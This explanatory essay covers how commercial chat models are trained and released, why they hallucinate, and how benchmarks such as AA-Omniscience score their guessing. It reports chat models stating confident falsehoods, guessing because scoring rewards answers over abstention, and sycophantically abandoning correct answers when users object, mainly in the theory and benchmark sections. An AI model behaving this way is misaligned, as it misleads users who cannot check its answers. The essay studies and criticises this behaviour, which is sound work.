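# Hallucination, trustworthiness and transparency in commercial chat models, and whether openness helps

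## How chat models are made and sold, and what openness means

A chat model is a program that writes replies to what a user types. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each contains a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine those probabilities. Most people use chat models through a website or an app, and businesses pay by the token to use them through a programming interface. Nearly all users take the model off the shelf, meaning they don't retrain it.

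Commercial chat models still state falsehoods with confidence and give way when users disagree. Their makers change them without notice and publish little about how they train them. One proposed remedy is openness, which means releasing the weights, training data, code and documentation so that people outside the company can examine them. Whether this helps depends on which of these a maker releases and what each contributes to the finished model.

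### From text predictor to chat model

Commercial makers rarely describe their training in enough detail to follow, so the clearest account comes from a model whose makers published everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, is small compared with the leading commercial models, but its training follows the usual order of steps.

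Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Given a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The program minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the average. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about six weeks. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. Customers of commercial makers normally cannot see which texts the maker used, filtered out or repeated for emphasis.

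Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions in the same style. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow requests, partly by having it imitate example responses and partly by rewarding good ones.

In the imitation stage, the model still learns to predict the next token, but it trains on example conversations, each a request followed by a good answer. Ai2's examples include synthetic ones with long written-out reasoning. Customers of a commercial model usually do not learn who or what wrote its examples, or whether any of them show an assistant admitting ignorance.

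The next stage trains the model on preferences. The training program takes two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and shifts the weights towards the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version that made ChatGPT famous, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Olmo 3 skips the second model and learns from the pairs directly. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) attribute the persuasiveness of chat models largely to training on human feedback. Customers normally can't see the judges' instructions or their actual choices. This matters because judges who like being agreed with can teach a model to please.

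The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against its tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. No such program exists for general conversation, so the reward there has to come from some judgement of quality. The customer cannot see which tasks the maker chose for this stage, or whether "I don't know" earned a higher reward than a wrong guess.

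Instruction tuning took about nine of the 56 days that Olmo 3 needed, but it has a large effect on how a model answers. Ai2 used the same base model to make one version that reasons at length before answering and another that answers briefly. The training recipe covers the whole training process: the data, with their order and mixture, the code, the settings and the reward signals.

### What the seller wraps around the model

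A commercial chatbot is a service that combines a model with other components. The operator puts a system prompt before the user's message. It contains standing instructions on tone and forbidden topics, the date and much else. Filters check the request, the reply or both, and can block or replace either. A search tool may add text from web pages to the model's input, in which case a wrong answer can come from a poor search, an inaccurate page or the model's misreading of an accurate one. Some makers publish their system prompts, and search results usually come with links, but the filters' rules are harder to find out.

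Routing is the practice of sending different requests to different models under one product name. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, notes that two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, got their benchmark scores "as deployed systems with fallbacks". A fallback is another model that handles a request when the first does not. A published score for such a product can therefore reflect more than one model, and a user who gets a poor answer may not know which model wrote it.

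The least visible part is compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This makes a model cheaper to run but may make its answers worse. 问舟 (2026), reporting for the Chinese technology site ITHome, put the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes with four. A seller can change the compression, like the prompt or the routing, without changing the product's name.

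### Four terms for what goes wrong

Suppose a user asks when a small town's railway station opened, and the true answer is 1884. If the model replies "1879", that is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. If it replies "I don't know", that is abstention. Calibration is the match, over many answers, between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If it gives a hundred opening dates as "80% sure", about eighty should be correct, and if only fifty are, the model is overconfident. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in a way that makes the answer less accurate. For example, the model answers 1884, the user says "I'm fairly sure it was 1890", and the model apologises and changes its answer to 1890.

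A model can have one of these faults without the other. For example, a model that always abstains never hallucinates, but it is useless. For this reason, the benchmark AA-Omniscience counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and defines the hallucination rate as the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on six has a rate of 24 out of 30, or 80%. Another that gets 50 right, gets ten wrong and abstains on 40 has a rate of 20%. The first model answers more questions correctly but has a far worse hallucination rate, and it may well be the worse model for someone who cannot check the answers.

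### Transparency, auditability and accountability

Transparency and auditability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is the availability of information about a model and its maker. Auditability, which is narrower, means that an outsider can test a claim about the model against evidence without relying on the maker's word. A company that publishes two hundred pages of its own test results becomes more transparent, but hardly more auditable if nobody else can rerun the tests.

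The standard account of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee can be a forum. A researcher who posts a serious flaw in a model online is not yet a forum, because the maker does not owe the researcher a reply. Accountability can also exist without much public transparency. Bank supervisors, for example, read confidential files and impose penalties, but the public sees little of what they read.

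### Levels of release

In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the Olmo models, describes openness as a spectrum. Four points on it are enough for most purposes.

Interface-only access is the most closed level, where outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. Claude Fable 5.2 is at this level. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), it led the publicly available proprietary models on 3 December 2026. Researchers can count wrong answers through an interface, and a lot of good research needs no other access.

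Open weights means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, whatever else the maker withholds. The leading example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Raschka found that the proprietary frontier had reached its score 93 days earlier. For twelve days in the autumn of 2026, the model was available only through Moonshot's paid interface. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it there on 23 October, when the company was promising the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observed that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until the weights arrived. This slightly overstates the problem, since Willison could already quote a score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, but no outsider could keep the version behind that score and test it again later.

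People who have a model's weights can read the exact probability of every token, inspect the calculations inside the model, remove the seller's prompt and filters, retrain the model for a hospital or a court, and run it on records that must not leave the building. The maker cannot take the copy back, which protects users but also makes harmful abilities harder to contain. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working software exploits before releasing the weights. Many people also lack the hardware to run such a large model. Even the 1.4-terabyte version is, as 问舟 points out, practically beyond a single machine with consumer graphics cards. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the cost of infrastructure was the most common complaint about open models, at 27%.

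Open weights with documentation are a further step towards openness. Lambert's main example of this in-between case is Nemotron, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA, which releases much of the training data but not all of it. Outsiders can then compare the maker's account with how the model behaves, search the published data, and attempt a rebuild. Documentation can help even without the data. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept back the training data when it released its R1 model in January 2025, but *AI Openness* (OpenUK, 2026) says the company Hugging Face was able to start on its own version within days because the accompanying papers were so good. Partial data cannot show that a false claim was absent from the training data, because the claim may be in the unpublished part.

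A fully open release includes the model's weights, training data, code and intermediate versions. One example is the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, now at version 1.5. Its developers, two Swiss technical universities and a national supercomputing centre, document its data, code, weights and methods. Another is Olmo 3, by Ettinger and colleagues. Outsiders can search everything such a model learned from, find the stage at which an error first appeared, or retrain the model with one ingredient changed. They can also rule out the possibility that benchmark questions leaked into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe cases where this had probably happened to an open-weight model with undisclosed data, so that training it with rewards unrelated to correctness raised its scores about as much as rewarding correct answers. Repeating the whole training is expensive. The team puts the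 computing for its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, though it also supplies smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments.

Few models meet the definition of open-source AI published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software. The AI definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, along with the training code and detailed information about the data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the required data information. Many companies use "open source" more loosely. Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Llama 2 as open source in 2023, although its licence obliged any firm with over 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms. OpenUK, an advocacy body that was Meta's partner in that launch, accepts that Llama 2 was never open source. Critics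 use the term "open-washing" for describing a model as open or open source while withholding what the term implies.

### The argument for openness

Liesenfeld and colleagues, who work on language at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argued for openness in a short 2023 paper that also scored fifteen would-be alternatives to ChatGPT on how open they were. Much of their argument concerns science. Experiments on a rented model depend on the provider continuing to offer it, as researchers found when OpenAI withdrew its Codex model at three days' notice. Open data, they add, lets people document a dataset's problems, a slow process that has sometimes led to the dataset's retraction. A laboratory or business that holds its own copy of a model is also less exposed to what they call "corporate whims".

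That independence depends on the licence. Lambert lists open-weight models that come with conditions, including Kimi K3 and early versions of Google's Gemma. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million, and the early Gemma terms let Google restrict use remotely. Courts have not tested many of these clauses.

The Radboud group, which proposes openness as a remedy, begins its conclusion by saying "Openness is not the full solution". It concedes that open data will not undo the harm of thoughtless deployment or settle the copyright questions about text taken from the web. This concession is easier to apply if we split the argument for openness into separate questions, because openness could succeed on one and fail on another.

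The 2023 paper offers no evidence that openness makes a model more accurate, and states that measuring performance was not its purpose. Later results are mixed. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads of the fully open Swiss model, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. In Ai2's own comparison of ten models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, Apertus came last on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with 70.2% against 88.8% for the open-weight Qwen 3. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts about often obscure people and things, the fully open Olmo 2 led with 37.2%, Apertus followed with 33.6%, and Qwen 3 scored 30.7%. Data, size and training method probably explain more of these gaps than openness does. The scores count only right answers, so they don't show how often a model guessed when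 it should have abstained.

There is a much stronger case that openness makes a model easier to check and adapt. This is true almost by definition, since each level of release permits tests that the previous level ruled out. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that researchers need the data, code and intermediate versions as well as the outputs to assess claims about reliability. Ai2 has an interest in saying so, as one of the few organisations that release all of these. It is uncertain how much outsiders find with this access, and whether their findings apply to the closed products that most people use.

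Liesenfeld and colleagues hoped openness would foster "a culture of accountability". In Bovens's terms, published weights and data give a forum better evidence for questioning the maker, provided that a forum exists and can demand a reply. Openness may also make it harder to say who the actor is. If a hospital downloads an open model, retrains it on its own records and runs it through a hosting company, and the model then invents a drug dose, the maker, the hospital and the hosting company might all have to explain themselves, and each can blame the other two.

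## Theory: why training and scoring produce confident false answers

Whether openness could make models more accurate depends partly on why they make false statements. The most complete explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI and the fourth is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They argue that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even if its training text contains none, and that the usual way of scoring models then discourages answers such as "I don't know".

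Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use a birthday as their standard example. For their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. In November 2025, the team asked the commercial models ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different meaning.

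### Why true training text still leads to false output

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model can write false sentences even if every sentence in its training text is true. They do this by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

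Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. The model passes a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model writes something false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test statements it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and is normally small after pretraining. When δ is small and there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right, the error rate must be at least about twice the misjudgement rate.

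The factor of two comes from how the test mixes true and false statements. The falsehoods share half of the test equally, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The model can also wrongly reject true statements. If the ones it rejects make up 20% of the training text, they make up 10% of the test, and a calibrated model also puts about 20% of its own output below the 1/|E| cut-off. There are |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E| if it falls below the cut-off, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that output. The rest must be errors.

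If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no information gives the one true date and the 364 false ones a probability of 1/365 each, just under the cut-off of 1/364. It rejects them all, including the true date, and so misjudges the half of the test where the true date appears. By the theorem, when the model generates a birthday, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

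A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it predicts text badly, so pretraining moves a model away from that behaviour. Pretraining also keeps δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling them all down or up would reduce the −log p loss, and training tends to find such improvements. Calibration here means that the model's output matches its training text, not that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays can have a large δ and still state its confidence accurately.

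### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it predict a new one. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20/100. To see why, we can treat each butterfly in turn as if it were the last one caught. It would have belonged to a new species only if no other butterfly in the collection shared its species, which is true of 20 of the 100.

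In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often a birthday question will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. On those questions no training method can beat chance. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses a neat trick here. Since the finished model cannot depend on dates that were missing from its data, we may as well imagine that someone picks those dates at random after training has ended. For N training statements about birthdays, the result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

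error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. Subtracting about 0.5 percentage points for the second term and 1.5 for the third leaves a floor of about 18% on the error rate if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20%, so the floor is close to the best achievable. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone would be about 90 percentage points, and the bound would be useless.

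This error rate is a share of all responses, unlike the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which leaves out the questions a model got right. The theorem assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. If they ask about obscure people more often than that, the true rate is probably higher.

The theory fits some cases well. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and capitals appear many times in the training text. Follow-up experiments also largely support the link between how often a fact appears and how accurately models recall it. Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear several times, yet chat models have been notorious for making up papers and books. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They may be right, but then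 a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

### Why scoring rewards a guess

The floor applies to base models. Instruction tuning can teach a model to abstain, and several techniques reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think the problem persists because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better whenever the search finds nothing useful.

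Suppose a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering gives the higher expected score only if p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k). With no penalty, this is true whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of three, more than 75%.

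The team looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer even on WildBench.

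SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows how much the penalty matters. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, the company reported that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. These are the scores per 100 questions under three penalties:

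| Penalty per error | Confidence needed to answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | above 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | above 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. By AA-Omniscience's definition, the hallucination rate is 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76) and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 out of 78). With a penalty of one or three points per error, both models score below one that never answers.

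Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again for the Nature paper and found the same pattern, with somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. They then added an instruction to each question to make a best guess, because only correct answers earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5%, and it overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions and got about six more right. The extra guesses were therefore right only about one time in ten, and most users would be better off without them.

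### Stating the penalty in the question

That added line is an example of what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, which explains in the question itself how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. But benchmark designers have usually applied them only when scoring, without telling the model what the penalty is. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a wrong acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the question states the penalty, a single model can guess freely when it is low and abstain when it is high. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

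In February 2026, researchers tested whether a developer guided by scores would adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. They ran the test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were all at or near the frontier at the time.

The safeguard reduced errors, but it looked like a mistake under ordinary scoring because it lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised all four scores. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. The safeguard helped slightly even with a stated penalty of zero, although in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

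Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models still guessed far too often without the safeguard and scored below zero.

This is good evidence that the scoring rule decides which technique looks better, but weaker evidence that scoring caused any existing model's hallucinations. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing them, which the team did not do. The explanation is plausible, though, because developers choose data and methods by benchmark score. Kalai and colleagues also accept that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, and a model that abstains well when told the stakes may still misjudge them in ordinary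 use.

### Preference training and the pull towards agreement

Human raters can also reward answers for qualities other than truth. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) summarise an early study by Sharma and colleagues (2023), which documented systematic sycophancy in five deployed assistants. They connect this sycophancy to raters' preference for answers that agree with them. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, takes such studies to suggest only that raters sometimes reward a pleasing or well-written answer more than a true one.

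Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chat model. A common kind of reward model sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose raters compare a wrong answer that agrees with the user and a correct one that contradicts the user, and 60% choose the wrong one. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training that maximises this reward pushes the chat model to agree every time, rather than 60% of the time, unless another part of the training recipe counteracts it.

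Imamura cites a 2024 study by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an explicit admission of ignorance. If raters share that preference, preference training will teach a model to guess confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

Müller and colleagues have since asked 193 people with no professional AI experience to look for problems directly, in supervised sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. Participants rated chat models on a scale from −1 to +1, giving factual accuracy an average of 0.34 but non-deceptive presentation only 0.09. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so these ratings are impressions, but people do seem to notice misleading presentation when asked to. Müller and colleagues also warn that a model that accepts a user's correction may only be accommodating the user.

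In sycophancy, unlike in the birthday example, the model may already have the fact. If it gives the right date and then drops it when the user objects, the singleton rate doesn't explain the error. Preference training has mixed effects. The preprint cites evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but also reprints OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

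### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training method could eliminate hallucination. It adapts a technique that Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof lists every possible model and every possible question in order, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A slightly more elaborate version makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

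The proof is valid, but it matters less in practice than the paper's title suggests. The "truth" in it is a function built to contradict the models, and has no connection to birthdays or case law. A model could also be wrong on infinitely many questions but very rarely wrong in use, for example if it failed only on questions longer than a million words. Most importantly, Xu and colleagues count any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the question has an answer.

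Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add an argument from the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on the problem, a programmer could correct them with a lookup table and so produce such an algorithm. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. But the model in this proof can only answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues recognise that a real model could refuse, and treat refusal as a failure of completeness.

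OpenAI replies in its blog post that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Recognizing when to abstain doesn't always require a larger model either. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori.

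OpenAI is right if hallucination means a false statement presented as fact, but the database-and-calculator system would be useless to most people. Imamura therefore asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. A statement in a formal theory of arithmetic may be provable, disprovable or neither. By a classical result, no program that always replies can answer yes to all the provable statements and no to all the disprovable ones. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. This limit does not apply to simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition only.

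Few people ask chatbots such questions, and for everyday questions the main limit is probably the data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title. That result depends on having enough training data of sufficient quality, according to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025). When no available text records a person's birthday, that data doesn't exist, and the only good answer is to abstain.

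### What the theory implies for openness

None of these explanations depends on how open a developer is. If two developers train the same model on the same text with the same rewards, the minimum error rate is the same regardless of how much they publish. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that releasing a model will by itself make it more accurate. A release could still help indirectly, for instance by letting outsiders retrain the model to abstain more often.

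Openness matters much more for checking the theory against real models. Interface access alone is enough to study the effect of scoring. Kalai and colleagues ran their four-model experiment through a commercial interface for $2,779 and published the code, so anyone with that budget can repeat the method on newer models. To test whether preference training rewarded agreement in a particular product, an outsider would also want the raters' instructions and choices.

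Nobody can calculate the floor without the training data, because doing so requires counting how often facts appear in it. Estimating δ also requires samples of that text and the probabilities the model assigns to them. Kalai and colleagues write that an auditor can "trivially estimate" δ, which is true only of an auditor who has both. Open weights supply the probabilities but not the text. OpenAI has both for its own models, but the paper gives no singleton rate for any of them, and its figure of 20% for birthdays is only an illustration.

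Even with the data, the count would be difficult. The theorem assumes that each fact is written only one way, but real text may give a birthday as a numerical date in one place and as "the day after Christmas" in another. For Olmo 3, a program would have to match such variants across trillions of tokens. The auditor would also need the base model from before instruction tuning, because the floor applies to that model.

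## Benchmark tests: how often models answer wrongly instead of abstaining

A tester can measure how often a model guesses without access to its training data, by sending it questions with known answers and sorting the replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. AA-Omniscience does this for both open and closed models. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 and revised it as v1.1 in October 2026, when it covered 86 models.

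### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that an AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then reworded or removed the ambiguous ones. For instance, more than one contract law case deals with remoteness of damage, so the agent changed "which case" to "which Privy Council case decided in 2020". The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard.

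The models have no search tool or documents, so they must answer from memory. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A separate language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so the grader should mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply saying that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

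Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three measures are then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, with a penalty of one point per error. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

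### Reading the hallucination rate

People easily mistake the hallucination rate for the share of a model's answers that are false. Even a specialist news article, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, wrongly defined it as the share of "false responses among all incorrect attempts", which would be 100% for every model.

For example, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right. Of the remaining 43, it answered 86%, or about 37, wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other six. So it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, not 86%, and its net score was 57 − 37 = 20.

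The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it abstained on, it has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions. Its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it makes no more errors than before.

When Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis wrote that its hallucination rate had regressed to 51%, from 39% for Kimi K2.6. But its accuracy had risen from 33% to 46%. The share of all questions that the model answered wrongly rose only from about 27% to 28%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from about 45% to 38%. The hallucination rate shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model also needs to know its accuracy.

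### How far scores have moved

For v1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others. Most models score lower on v1.1 as a result, so its scores are not comparable with those from v1.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. This implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, although the rate could be from 51% to 63% because the published scores are rounded.

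Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on v1.1, at 4%. Their accuracy at those settings can't be above about 66%, because higher accuracy would have put their net scores in the top three, which all belong to settings of Fable 5.2. They therefore answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but they answer at most about four in 100 wrongly. If the benchmark deducted three points for each error instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to 43, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate could score higher by getting only half the questions right. Gemini 4 may well be the better choice for a user who cannot check the answers.

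The September 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-6 series use v1. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest setting, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy was also four points higher, so it gave fewer wrong answers overall. At a slightly lower setting, its net score was 44, which then ranked first, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

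The table gives v1 scores for some other models, from oldest to newest. The shares of wrong answers and GPT-5's net score are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers (share of all questions) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | closed | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | closed | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 53% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
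| Kimi K2.6 | open | 33% | 39% | 27% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 46% | 51% | 28% | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |

The highest accuracy on v1 rose from 39% at launch to 67% ten months later. Hallucination rates have no such trend. OpenAI's rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell with Astra. The rate for Anthropic's Opus models rose by 14 points to 50% in July 2026 with Opus 5, which answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder.

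Google showed that a developer can reduce guessing quickly. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from about 40% to 22%, with almost no change in accuracy.

Small differences between v1 scores from different months mean little. In June 2026, The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5, but in September Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 63.6%. In August, Artificial Analysis switched to a different grading model and updated its published scores. This may explain part of the change, although most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall index of ability.

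### Open and closed models on the same test

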